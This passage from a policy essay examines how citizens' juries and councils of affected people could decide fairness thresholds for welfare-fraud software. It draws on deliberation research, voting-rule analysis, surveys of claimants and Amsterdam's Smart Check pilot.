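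Group members saw those who spoke more as more influential. After the discussion, everyone privately named the group's most influential member. Where women were in the minority, a woman was named most often, alone or tied, in 13% of the groups with majority rule and 25% of those with unanimity. Under majority rule, this never happened in groups with only one woman. Interruptions may be part of the reason. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that when women were few and the majority decided, they faced a negative balance of interruptions and then lost influence in their own eyes and in others'.

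Requiring unanimity did not produce equality between white people and people of colour. In *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg studied mock juries of six in Phoenix, Arizona, which had to agree on how much a company should pay as punishment for harming someone. White jurors spoke about 141 words more on average than jurors of colour and were more than twice as likely to become foreperson. The speaking gap remained after the researchers accounted for jurors' preferences, and having a second person of colour on the jury did not close it.

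Elder and colleagues also knew each juror's private preference before the discussion, so they could count how often the other jurors mentioned it. The others mentioned the preference of a juror who disagreed with the rest of the group less often when that juror was a person of colour than when the juror was white. This probably affected the verdicts, because about 60% of the juries chose the punishment they had mentioned most.

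The transcripts offer some support for Young's point about ways of speaking. Jurors of colour more often used words about suffering and fairness, while white jurors used more legal and analytical terms, but both groups raised similar topics. The recordings date from 1999 to 2001. Only ten of the 407 juries had three or more people of colour, so the results don't show what happens in more evenly mixed groups.

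### Smaller gaps in facilitated forums

None of these groups had an outside facilitator to draw people out, and most spent less than half an hour on the task. The gaps look smaller in forums with more support. Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which mixed randomly selected citizens with politicians between 2012 and 2014, made design choices to include women. *Women's voices in a deliberative assembly* (2021) reports that women participated more than men in the convention's facilitated small groups, whatever the topic or the number of women in the group.

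*Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* (Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues, 2021) analysed 275 moderated online discussions in which more than 1,600 people typed their contributions. Participants could not interrupt or see each other. Women and men contributed about equally overall, but the oldest participants and those who were not white contributed less. Most differences were small. Many participants were students or came from civic groups' mailing lists, and the researchers did not randomly vary the format, so it is unclear how much of the equality was due to typing or moderation.

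A jury on algorithmic bias would differ from both the experiments and the online forums. Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, points out that no experiment can reproduce the full complexity of deliberation. The percentages from groups of five strangers are therefore a poor guide to what would happen among 18 people over several days. All the participants in the Karpowitz experiment were white, and none of this research covered benefit claimants or people whom software had wrongly flagged.

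The likely sources of inequality do carry over to juries. A jury's small groups are about the size of those in the experiments, so an organiser has good reason to avoid seating one woman with four or five men, especially if the table will decide by majority. The Phoenix results suggest that seating two claimants together would not be enough to get them an equal hearing. The job-seekers in the Austrian study who gave up on the explanations were grouped only with other job-seekers, so a separate table for claimants would not solve the problem either.

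The organiser can at least check for unequal influence. Jurors could privately record their preferred threshold before the discussion, and an assistant could then time the speakers and count how often the others took up each preference. If the claimants had said little by the end of the first day, the facilitator would still have time to intervene.

### C-JuRI and the Australian jury on health care

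*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) turns the OECD's criteria for judging deliberation into a 77-item checklist, the Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI). Evaluators look for evidence in juror questionnaires, discussion transcripts and planning documents. The items include whether organisers paid jurors, whether jurors weighed trade-offs and whether they had the final say over the wording of their recommendations.

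The researchers tried it on their own 2023 jury, in which 28 Australians considered when, if ever, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The jurors worked online for 15 days, then met in Sydney for three. They set their own ground rules and returned to them throughout.

There was evidence that the jury met 67 of the items, though 11 of those had room for improvement. It failed three because the organisers had not published the names of everyone who influenced the design, had not told jurors who chose the evidence, and had not published those people's conflicts of interest. One item did not apply, and the researchers added the other six too late to test them.

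The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, although people are often poor judges of their own understanding. Nearly a third wanted more time, even though each had worked for at least 24 hours. Frost and colleagues suspect the question was too broad. A choice between a few thresholds would be narrower, but jurors would have to learn more statistics.

Three of the 28 did not agree that everybody had an equal opportunity to speak, and six commented that some people spoke more than others. The researchers suggest that co-facilitators watch for people who are not having a say. They also changed the question to ask only whether all jurors had opportunities to express their views, because jurors need not all speak for the same length of time. That reason is sound, but the new question is also easier to agree with.

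C-JuRI is useful for checking how organisers ran a jury, but less useful for detecting unequal influence. When an item had many supporting quotations, the evaluators selected only one or two as evidence, so a jury in which three people gave nearly all the reasons could pass the item on giving reasons. Three of the four evaluators had also helped to plan and moderate the jury, and they recommend using an independent observer where there is money for one.

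### From discussion to a decision

A jury can decide by consensus, where everyone accepts the result even if it isn't their first choice. A single juror can then block a decision, which gives the others a reason to listen. Consensus can also put pressure on the last juror who disagrees, particularly late on the final afternoon.

A simple majority in a jury of 18 is ten votes. An odd number of jurors would avoid ties between two options. A two-thirds supermajority takes 12 votes and prevents narrow victories, but the office has to say in advance what happens if no option gets that many. If the current threshold stays in place by default, seven jurors can block a change. An organiser could also require a separate majority among jurors from the affected group.

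The online forums that Kennedy and colleagues studied had a stricter rule. An action became part of the group's "common ground" only if at least 75% of participants supported it and said they could live with its trade-off. A welfare jury could ask the same two questions, so that nobody could vote for fewer wrongful flags without also accepting the extra missed cases.

Whatever the voting rule, jurors should vote privately, as they did in Manchester, and the report should give the vote counts. Under the OECD criteria, outvoted jurors should also be free to write a minority report. If two claimants lose a vote by 16 to 2, the office can read why they objected.

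### When majorities go in circles

With three or more options, there may be none that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose the welfare jury considers Option 1 (equally reliable flags), Option 2 (equal risk for honest people) and replacing the software with random checks, and the jurors fall into three blocs.

| Bloc | Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
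| Wants to find faulty claims | 7 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Drop it |
| Wants equal risk | 7 | Option 2 | Drop it | Option 1 |
| Distrusts software | 4 | Drop it | Option 1 | Option 2 |

The jurors in the last bloc would rather have no software, but if the office keeps it, they object to giving the two groups different thresholds. Every juror's ranking makes sense, yet Option 1 beats Option 2 by 11 to 7, Option 2 beats dropping the software by 14 to 4, and dropping the software beats Option 1 by 11 to 7.

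If the facilitator holds two votes, and the winner of the first faces the remaining option in the second, the option left out of the first vote always wins. An office that wanted to keep its current setting, Option 1, could hold the first vote between Option 2 and dropping the software, and the second between the winner and Option 1.

Ranked ballots always produce a result, but the result depends on how the organiser counts them. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, Option 2 wins with 21 points, against 18 for Option 1 and 15 for dropping the software. If the organiser instead eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, which is dropping the software, and transfers its votes, Option 1 beats Option 2 by 11 to 7. The organiser should therefore publish the counting method before the vote and the result of every head-to-head comparison afterwards.

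Cycles can't arise if the options lie on a single line, such as thresholds from strict to lenient, and each juror prefers settings closer to their favourite. The jury could vote on whether to use the software at all and then, separately, on the threshold. But splitting a question can leave jurors choosing between versions of something they voted against. The Manchester jurors voted on whether patients should have any choice about the use of their records, and later on whether patients should have to opt in or opt out. Eight of the 17 in one jury had voted against offering a choice, but still had to say which kind they preferred.

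### What a vote among 18 people can show

A commissioning body may want to treat the vote as an estimate of what the public would think if everyone had heard the evidence. If that informed public were evenly divided, about 95% of random juries of 18 would fall within 23 percentage points of an even split, because

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 18) = 0.23

A jury could therefore easily produce a clear majority by chance.

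| Vote | Chance of a result at least this lopsided, either way, if the public is evenly split |
|---|---|
| 10–8 | 81% |
| 11–7 | 48% |
| 12–6 | 24% |
| 13–5 | 10% |
| 14–4 | 3% |

By the usual statistical standard, only a vote of 14 to 4 or wider would be good evidence that most of the informed public agreed. This assumes that the organiser drew the jurors at random from everyone, but in practice they come from volunteers. It also assumes that the jurors reached their opinions independently, but they are supposed to influence one another in discussion. Schwartzberg notes that the best-known mathematical argument for juries, the Condorcet jury theorem, leaves out deliberation. According to the theorem, if each juror judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger jury's majority is more likely to be right.

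Statisticians allow for shared influences by multiplying the margin of error by √(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the size of the jury and r is the correlation between two jurors' votes that comes from sitting on the same jury. Nobody knows r for a jury on bias. If it were 0.1, the margin of error for 18 jurors would rise from 23 percentage points to 38, and the vote would be about as precise as a poll of seven people who had never met.

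A vote of 10 to 8 for Option 2 would thus show that informed people disagree and that each option has serious support, but not that the public prefers Option 2. It might not even match the jurors' own views later that day. One of the Manchester juries voted by 9 to 8 to give patients a choice about their records. In a private questionnaire at the end of the same day, 14 of the 17 jurors favoured a choice and two opposed it.

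The office might still adopt Option 2, since it has to use some threshold and 18 informed people have at least examined the alternatives. It should then publish the count and the reasons on both sides, and set a date to review the decision. The jury gives firmer guidance about options that hardly anyone wants. If 15% of the informed public favoured an option, a random jury of 18 would give it no votes only about 5% of the time.

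### Whether parallel juries help

A second jury adds a separate discussion as well as more people. With a correlation of 0.1 within each jury, two juries of 18 would have a combined margin of error of 27 points, compared with 35 for a single jury of 36. Eighteen groups of 25, the number in Dienel's consumer protection project, would reduce the margin to about 9 points. Few agencies would pay for that to set one threshold, but two or three juries would at least show whether a verdict depends on who happened to be on the jury.

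The two Manchester juries heard the same witnesses and considered seven kinds of organisation that might want access to patient records. Their majorities agreed on five. Both refused insurance companies, for example, by 14 to 3 and 16 to 1. On the other two, local authorities planning care homes and a private company comparing hospitals' death rates after surgery, one jury voted in favour by 10 to 7 and the other against by 11 to 6. Differences of that size can easily arise by chance. Chance may also explain why the juries in Manchester and Coventry disagreed about recruitment. Tully and colleagues do not treat their findings as statistically generalisable.

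Agreement between juries is less reassuring if they share a facilitator, a briefing and a set of witnesses, because a slant in any of these would influence both juries in the same direction. Disagreement is useful even though it leaves the office without a verdict. If one welfare jury chose Option 1 and the other Option 2, the office could compare the recordings and might find that a claimant had spoken at length in one room and hardly at all in the other.

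## Can other citizens speak for the people affected?

The software will never assess most members of a representative jury. In the welfare office's city, 2,000 of the 100,000 adults claim benefits, so a jury of 30 that mirrored the city would have one claimant at most. The other jurors would be deciding how much risk of wrongful investigation other people should face. They might still decide well if they knew what claimants want, or could find out during the jury's sessions.

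### How well non-claimants guess

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested this question in three surveys with 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first two, from 2022, participants rated whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program decide on a benefit application, from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). The program was faster but wrongly rejected more people. Americans rated 36 combinations of time saved and additional wrongful rejections, in which the program saved one to six weeks of an eight-week wait and wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more people. The British survey concerned Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households, and had 20 combinations, with up to three weeks saved of a four-week wait and up to 20% more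 wrongful rejections.

About half of the participants answered for themselves. The rest answered from the other group's point of view, with claimants answering as taxpayers and non-claimants as claimants. In the UK, they earned three pence for each answer within five points of the other group's average, on top of a £1.60 fee.

| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
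| Extra wrongful rejections people would accept to save a week | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| How much less favourable claimants were to the program | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Non-claimants' overestimate of claimants' acceptance | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Claimants' underestimate of non-claimants' acceptance | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not significant) |

In all 36 American combinations and all 20 British ones, claimants were on average less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide. Non-claimants who answered as claimants hardly allowed for this. In the UK, their scores were only about 1.5 points lower than those of non-claimants who answered for themselves, when the true difference was 5.7. In the US, they did not adjust in the right direction. British claimants, by contrast, predicted non-claimants' answers with no significant bias. The asymmetry was less clear in the US,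 where both groups made errors of similar size and only about 95 claimants made predictions.

Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that British non-claimants were better at guessing claimants' preferences if they had claimed other benefits, knew claimants or expected to claim soon. The study therefore doesn't support seating former claimants or claimants' relatives when an organiser cannot find current claimants. A right of appeal to a human official had no significant effect on people's preferences. Among both claimants and non-claimants, versions of the program that people disliked more also tended to lower their trust in a government that used it.

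In the third survey, from December 2024, claimants cared less about speed than non-claimants did, but they did not mind wrongful rejections more. Eight hundred Americans, half of them claimants, chose one AI program from each of 30 pairs. They read that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of applicants. The programs cut the wait by up to half, but could raise the rate of wrongful rejections to as much as 45%. The largest increase in wrongful rejections lowered a program's chance of being chosen by 58 percentage points among claimants and 64 among non-claimants. Halving the wait raised that chance by 11 points among claimants and 19 among non-claimants.

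Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy. Claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy, but showed no significant bias in judging how much they cared about speed. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may prioritise other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. A juror who favours quick software out of sympathy for people waiting for money could therefore be wrong about what those people want.

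In their 2024 preprint, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan covered only the first two surveys, with 2,449 participants, and concluded that non-claimants had no insight into claimants' preferences. In the published version, the researchers say only that claimants' estimates were closer to the truth, a claim that fits the data better.

The gaps between claimants and non-claimants are modest. When British participants scored a program that was just as fast and accurate as a public servant, their scores had a standard deviation of about 29 points, five times the average difference between the two groups. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with that spread, a randomly chosen claimant will be more favourable to the program than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 44% of the time. One claimant on a jury is therefore an unreliable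 guide to what claimants think, even though the groups differ on average.

The participants were also paid volunteers who answered alone online, without hearing from witnesses or each other. They weighed speed against wrongful rejections, not one group's errors against another's. The results describe what jurors are likely to believe about claimants when a jury begins, but don't show what they would believe after spending several days with some claimants.

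### Whether discussion corrects the error

To correct this, a facilitator might ask jurors to imagine being investigated. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether imagining yourself in another person's place helps you judge their thoughts and feelings. The tasks included guessing emotions from faces, spotting lies and predicting a partner's preferences. About two-thirds of people in a preliminary survey expected the instruction to help. It did not. If anything, it made people slightly less accurate, and it occasionally made them more confident. In the last experiment, people who talked to the other person did become more accurate, because they got new information.

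The explanation probably also applies to jurors guessing how a stranger feels about a welfare threshold, although that is very different from guessing a partner's taste in films. Jurors who are told to imagine a claimant's life can draw only on what they already believe about claimants, but they may hear something new if they ask one.

There is some evidence that such conversations can improve relations between groups. Fishkin, Luskin and Kim (2019), in *Intergroup contact in deliberative contexts*, reached this conclusion from two deliberative polls, one in Australia with 339 people and one in Bulgaria with 230. They compared participants whose small groups included Aboriginal or Roma members with participants whose groups did not. But people who feel warmer towards a group may still hold mistaken beliefs about it. A juror might come to like the claimants at the table and still wrongly assume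 that they want faster decisions.

Who is present also seems to affect what jurors decide. The philosopher Nir Eyal (2026) writes in *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* that research shows deliberation tends to favour disadvantaged groups who have members in the forum, but not disadvantaged groups in general. A small forum has no members from most small minorities, so Eyal thinks it might even favour large, advantaged groups at those minorities' expense. If so, a welfare jury that included claimants but no migrants might become more generous to claimants without becoming any fairer to migrant claimants.

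No study appears to have measured whether jurors' estimates of affected people's preferences get more accurate over the course of a jury. The welfare office could test this cheaply by surveying a few hundred claimants about the options and having jurors privately guess the results on the first and last days. It could also show jurors the survey results before they vote, which would correct their errors more reliably than relying on discussion alone.

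### Six votes out of thirty

Jurors who better understand what claimants want can still vote against it. Suppose six members of a 30-person jury are claimants, which is 20%, the same share as in the representative American sample. The other 24 could adopt a threshold that all six claimants opposed, whether the office required a simple majority (16 votes), two-thirds (20 votes) or even 80% (24 votes). In general, m claimants on a jury of n people can block a proposal by themselves only if it needs more than n − m votes. Here that means at least 25 votes, and that rule would also let any other six jurors block a change.

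This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. If the 24 participants overestimate how readily claimants would accept the software, they may vote for it believing they are helping.

An organiser can change the number of claimants or the effect of their votes. The table assumes that a proposal normally passes with 16 votes.

| Arrangement | Claimants among the 30 | Can the others pass a proposal that every claimant opposes? | Main cost |
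|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional jury | 6 | Yes | None beyond the usual |
| Oversampling | 12 | Yes, with 18 votes | The jury no longer mirrors the population |
| Reserved seats | 6, guaranteed | Yes | Someone has to decide who qualifies |
| Separate session first | 6 | Yes | More time and money |
| Double majority | 6 | No | Three claimants can defeat 27 other jurors |
| Veto by five of the six | 6 | No | The current setting is harder to change |

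Oversampling means giving a group more seats than its share of the population. If 12 of the 30 jurors are claimants, the other 18 could pass a proposal by simple majority but would need two claimants' votes for two-thirds. Claimants could block a simple majority on their own only if they held at least 15 seats. To have more claimants speak without changing the balance of votes, an organiser can give each of the 12 half a vote and each of the others one and a third. The claimants' combined weight is then 20% again, so they are as easy to outvote as they were before oversampling. As an estimate of public opinion, the weighted result is about as precise as an unweighted vote by 26 people.

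Reserved seats, which only claimants can fill, guarantee that claimants are present, which a lottery among all adults often fails to do. But they give claimants no more votes than the same number of seats won by chance. The organiser could fill them by a lottery among claimants or ask claimants' organisations to nominate people. Nominees would probably be more experienced speakers and could report back to their organisations' members, but they would be less typical of claimants, most of whom don't belong to an organisation.

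A double majority requires a majority of the whole jury and a majority of its claimants, so a proposal needs at least 16 votes, including at least four from the six claimants. This gives the claimants real power, but very few people hold it. If 60% of all claimants favoured a proposal, six claimants drawn at random would still block it 46% of the time, and twelve would block it 33% of the time.

A veto can have a higher bar. If a proposal passed unless at least five of the six claimants voted against it, they would block a proposal that 60% of claimants supported only 4% of the time. But they would also fail to stop most proposals that 60% of claimants opposed, about 77% of them. The office could instead give the veto to a standing council of benefit recipients, which would have time to consult others. (Amsterdam's Participation Council is such a body, though it only advises the city.)

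Double majorities and vetoes work less well for disputes about bias than for disputes between claimants and everyone else, because the people affected are on both sides. Moving from Option 1 (equally reliable flags) to Option 2 (equal risk for honest people) would help honest claimants in group A and harm those in group B. If each group had a veto, B could block this move, and A could block the reverse move if the office had started with Option 2. Whichever threshold the developers happened to choose first would therefore stay in place.

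A veto is also of little use to people who object to the present setting, since it can only prevent a change. The office could decide in advance that a blocked vote suspends the software until the jury finds something acceptable to both sides. This rule would give claimants a strong bargaining position, and an agency that depended on the software would be unlikely to agree to it.

Publishing the claimants' votes separately is much easier. A result of 24 to 6 can look like broad agreement even if all six dissenters were claimants. But the group is small, and if its members all vote the same way, the separate count reveals how each of them voted, so the organiser should ask for their consent before publishing it.

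### Meeting separately first

Claimants could also discuss the options among themselves before joining the other jurors, which political scientists call enclave deliberation. Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016), in *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, recommend it as one stage of a larger process, for people who share a weaker position in society but not necessarily an opinion. Among themselves, people don't have to speak for their whole group. They can discover that they disagree, practise making their case and raise issues the organisers overlooked.

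The most detailed test took place in Silicon Valley in October 2006, when about 40 cities there were planning a wireless broadband network. *Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) describes a panel of 12 people, all from groups with little access to broadband at home, such as disabled, elderly, rural or low-income residents. The panel met for three weekends, questioned 11 experts and had to agree on recommendations. A control group of 15 similar people answered surveys but did not meet.

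The panel learned a good deal. At the start, none of the 12 members could say how the United States ranked among OECD countries for broadband subscribers per head. A month after the conference, three-quarters could, while the control group had hardly changed. These results are more encouraging than those of the Austrian job-seekers, perhaps because the Californians had three weekends, a facilitator and experts to question.

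A blind panellist also described having his identity stolen, and others shared his worries about privacy and security. Abdullah and colleagues, two of whom had helped to organise the conference, admit that they had not anticipated the issue, which became a major part of the recommendations. They doubt that it would have become so prominent if the 12 had been spread among better-off people with antivirus software.

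Critics of enclaves fear that like-minded people will silence doubters and push each other towards extremes. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known source of this warning, but he also thinks some isolation lets low-status groups develop ideas that deserve a hearing. In California, the panellists reported more disagreement as the weekends went on. By the end, all 12 could name an important difference of opinion within the group. They split over whether poor households should get free broadband, because some feared a free service would be worse. They settled on a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price service.

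Abdullah and colleagues summarise a Finnish experiment on immigration that was a harder test because the organisers grouped people by opinion. Supporters, opponents and mixed groups all moved towards looser restrictions. The supporters became slightly more extreme, but those who changed their minds most reported little social pressure. People in the like-minded groups also learned as much as those in the mixed ones.

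The Californian evidence comes from 12 people. The researchers were also the organisers, and assignment to the control group was not strictly random. Few of the 12 had firm opinions on municipal broadband, which was a new issue, and Abdullah and colleagues think enclaves are less likely to polarise on such issues. Claimants may have no view on false discovery rates, but many will arrive with strong feelings about the welfare office.

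Larger projects have used separate groups without obvious trouble. *Evaluating community deliberations about health research priorities* covers 519 people from underrepresented communities in Michigan, who met in 47 groups. Participation was well distributed, and on average people supported using their group's decision to inform policymakers. They learned about health disparities but not about health research, so a good discussion does not guarantee technical knowledge. In *Testing a deliberative democracy method with citizens of African ancestry*, on targeted screening for hereditary cancer risk, participants rated their willingness to accept a group decision they disagreed with at an average of 8.8 out of 10. Neither result shows that participants would have fared worse in mixed groups.

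Alice Siu of Stanford University's Center for Deliberative Democracy finds no evidence that deliberation must reproduce social inequality in mixed forums designed to make participation more equal. Where facilitation is good, her finding weakens the case for holding separate sessions with disadvantaged groups. But Abdullah and colleagues point out that most of the research with encouraging results comes from deliberative polls, which, unlike citizens' juries, don't end in a group decision.

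How the separate session connects to the joint one matters most for the welfare office. Before an Australian deliberative poll on reconciliation with Indigenous people, Indigenous participants met in several regions, and their discussions informed the proposals the national meeting considered. Everyday Democracy, the American organisation where Abdullah works, designed a series of discussions on racism with two optional sessions for people of the same background, six mixed sessions and a final separate one. A similar plan would let claimants add an option to the menu before the other jurors see it, and meet separately again to discuss their views before the vote.

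The separate session need not be limited to the six claimants on the jury. With another weekend, the office could invite 20 or 30 claimants, including people from both group A and group B, to choose what the six should raise. Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of preparation changes how the other 24 jurors vote. The California panel made its recommendations to officials and companies, and never had to persuade a majority of other citizens.

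### Whether affected people are too interested to decide

One objection to giving claimants extra seats or a veto is that they would be judging their own case, since a claimant gains from a lenient threshold whether or not it is fair. In the welfare office's example, 600 of the 2,000 claims are faulty. If six claimants are chosen at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them has a faulty claim, possibly without knowing it, and would be helping to decide how closely the office checks claims.

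Taxpayers have an interest too. They pay for the faulty claims that the office misses, but they will never face an investigation through the software unless they make a claim themselves. Eyal observes that ordinary members of a deliberative forum can be as partial as officials, giving public-spirited reasons for what suits them or their relatives. If having an interest disqualified a juror, nobody in the city could serve. A panel of foreigners might be impartial, but it would know even less about what an investigation is like.

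The two interests differ in size, however. If each missed faulty claim cost 1,000 euros, the 60 additional ones under Option 2 would cost each adult in the city 60 cents. An honest claimant whom the office investigates might lose weeks of income. Taxpayers can be fair-minded about the threshold because they have so little to lose, which is a good argument for having them on the jury. For the same reason, they can easily give the question too little attention.

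Abdullah and colleagues don't think disadvantaged people should have to set their interests aside, because how a policy affects them is part of the evidence on whether it is fair. But they expect disadvantaged people to consider others' basic interests and to give reasons that others could accept. That is a reasonable standard for every juror. A claimant from group A who says "I don't want to be investigated" has given the jury a fact to consider, but should also give a reason that could be accepted by an honest person in group B who would be investigated instead.

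The surveys also don't suggest that claimants would vote as a bloc. Their average differed from everyone else's by only about six points out of 100, and in the third survey they gave wrongful rejections slightly less weight than non-claimants did. Claimants' stake in the outcome is a good reason not to let them set the threshold alone, and it counts against a veto that three people could use. But it is a poor reason to keep them off the jury or give them only one seat.

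## A council of affected people: Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

In late 2021, while Amsterdam was developing software to select welfare applications for investigation, officials took the plan to the Participation Council, a standing body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council advised the city to stop. Officials carried on, tried the software on real applicants in 2023, and then gave it up because they could not rule out that it discriminated. The case shows how affected people responded when a city consulted them about a particular system, but not how a citizens' jury would perform, because the council's members were not chosen by lottery. The city later released enough data for outsiders to check how the software treated people.

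### The software

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home without notice. An investigation can delay the first payment. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports figures from an official showing that the city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. The article comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

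The city began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to run fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them, and it expected to save 2.4 million euros a year. It also had reason to be careful, because in the same year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

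Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as whether applicants had received benefits before, what assets they had and how many addresses the city had on file. None of the features recorded gender, nationality or ethnic background, and the developers also avoided postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application really needed investigating, another would investigate it and a third would decide on the benefit.

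The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The files recorded caseworkers' conclusions, so if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was partly a matter of interpretation. More than half of the files carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people on welfare. A model trained on such files is likely to flag too many people when used on ordinary applicants.

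### Which group was worse off

To test whether the model treated groups equally, the city had to choose a measure of equality. Officials chose the false positive share, which is the number of wrongful flags in a group divided by the number of people in the group, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions rather than the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

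Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model, using totals that the city supplied.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

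Among people whose applications gave no reason for an investigation, the software flagged about one in four Dutch applicants and more than two in five non-Dutch applicants. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. A critic and a defender of the software could each have quoted a correct figure, as ProPublica and Northpointe did about COMPAS.

The measures conflict because the base rates differ. The figures imply that staff judged 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants to be worth investigating. Both shares are far above the usual 7%, so these people were probably not typical welfare applicants. If staff were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the difference in base rates is due to bias.

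With these base rates, a model could pass the city's chosen test and still leave honest non-Dutch applicants worse off than honest Dutch ones. Suppose the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants. Only about 40 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants had nothing worth investigating, compared with 53 in every 100 Dutch ones, so the same number of wrongful flags per 100 applicants would have fallen on fewer people. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 34% risk of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. The city could defend that result on the grounds that each community would bear an equal number of needless investigations for its size. Officials made the choice in Amsterdam, but a jury could have decided whether that reason was good enough.

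### How the council differed from a jury

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), a municipal ordinance, set out the council's rules. The council had up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for individual clients, meaning people covered by the laws on welfare and sheltered employment. The other seats went to organisations that represented clients, including trade unions, with no more than one seat each. Members served for three years and could serve one further term. The city's executive set the profile for candidates and appointed the council's nominees. The council was supposed to reflect the mix of clients, but apart from the seats set aside for them, the ordinance provided for no quotas or lottery to achieve this.

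The Participation Council could advise on any part of the city's welfare policy without being asked, whereas a citizens' jury answers the question it receives and then disbands. The council met the department's director every two months and the responsible alderman, a member of the city's executive, twice a year. The executive had to weigh its advice but could reject it. When officials asked for advice, the council had four weeks to respond and could take another four. Officials would disregard anything it sent after that.

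The city paid members' expenses and supplied a civil servant as secretary, so the council was less independent of the welfare department than a jury with an outside organiser would be. But the ordinance required the executive to make sure that serving on the council did not harm clients in their dealings with the department. Fear of such harm might keep claimants off a jury.

One longtime member, Anke van der Vliet, helped found a group called Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and a lottery among them would be very unlikely to pick anyone with as much experience. It would also pick fewer people who had spent decades in disputes with the welfare department.

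### The advice to stop

*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), written for the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the consultation. In late 2021 the project team gave the council a detailed presentation on the software's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis. Members asked questions and later deliberated by themselves. Two more meetings followed, but the account mentions no independent or opposing witness, which even a modest jury would have had.

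In March 2022 the council advised the city to end the experiment. It considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory. It thought the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and it objected to running algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the method was "disproportionate".

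Smart Check was meant to detect mistakes as well as fraud, so 3% understates what it might have found. But the council's point still holds with the 7% that caseworkers flagged. Of every 100 people whose personal data the software would have processed, more than 90 had given caseworkers no cause for suspicion.

The city acted on part of the advice. Developers reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. But officials did not accept the main recommendation, and they prepared a pilot with approval from the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The elected city council learned about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, and had no vote on it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, thought the words "algorithm" and "fraud prevention" in one sentence deserved a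 discussion. The Participation Council had made much the same complaint a year earlier.

The affected people therefore influenced what went into the model but not whether the city would use it. Neither the city's account nor the journalists' mentions anyone asking them which fairness measure to equalise. They also gave their advice too early to see how the model treated different groups. The presentation had covered bias, but the city's analysts did not find the first model's heavy bias against migrants until May 2022, two months after the council had advised stopping and withdrawn.

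### Correcting the model

The May test used applications from between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

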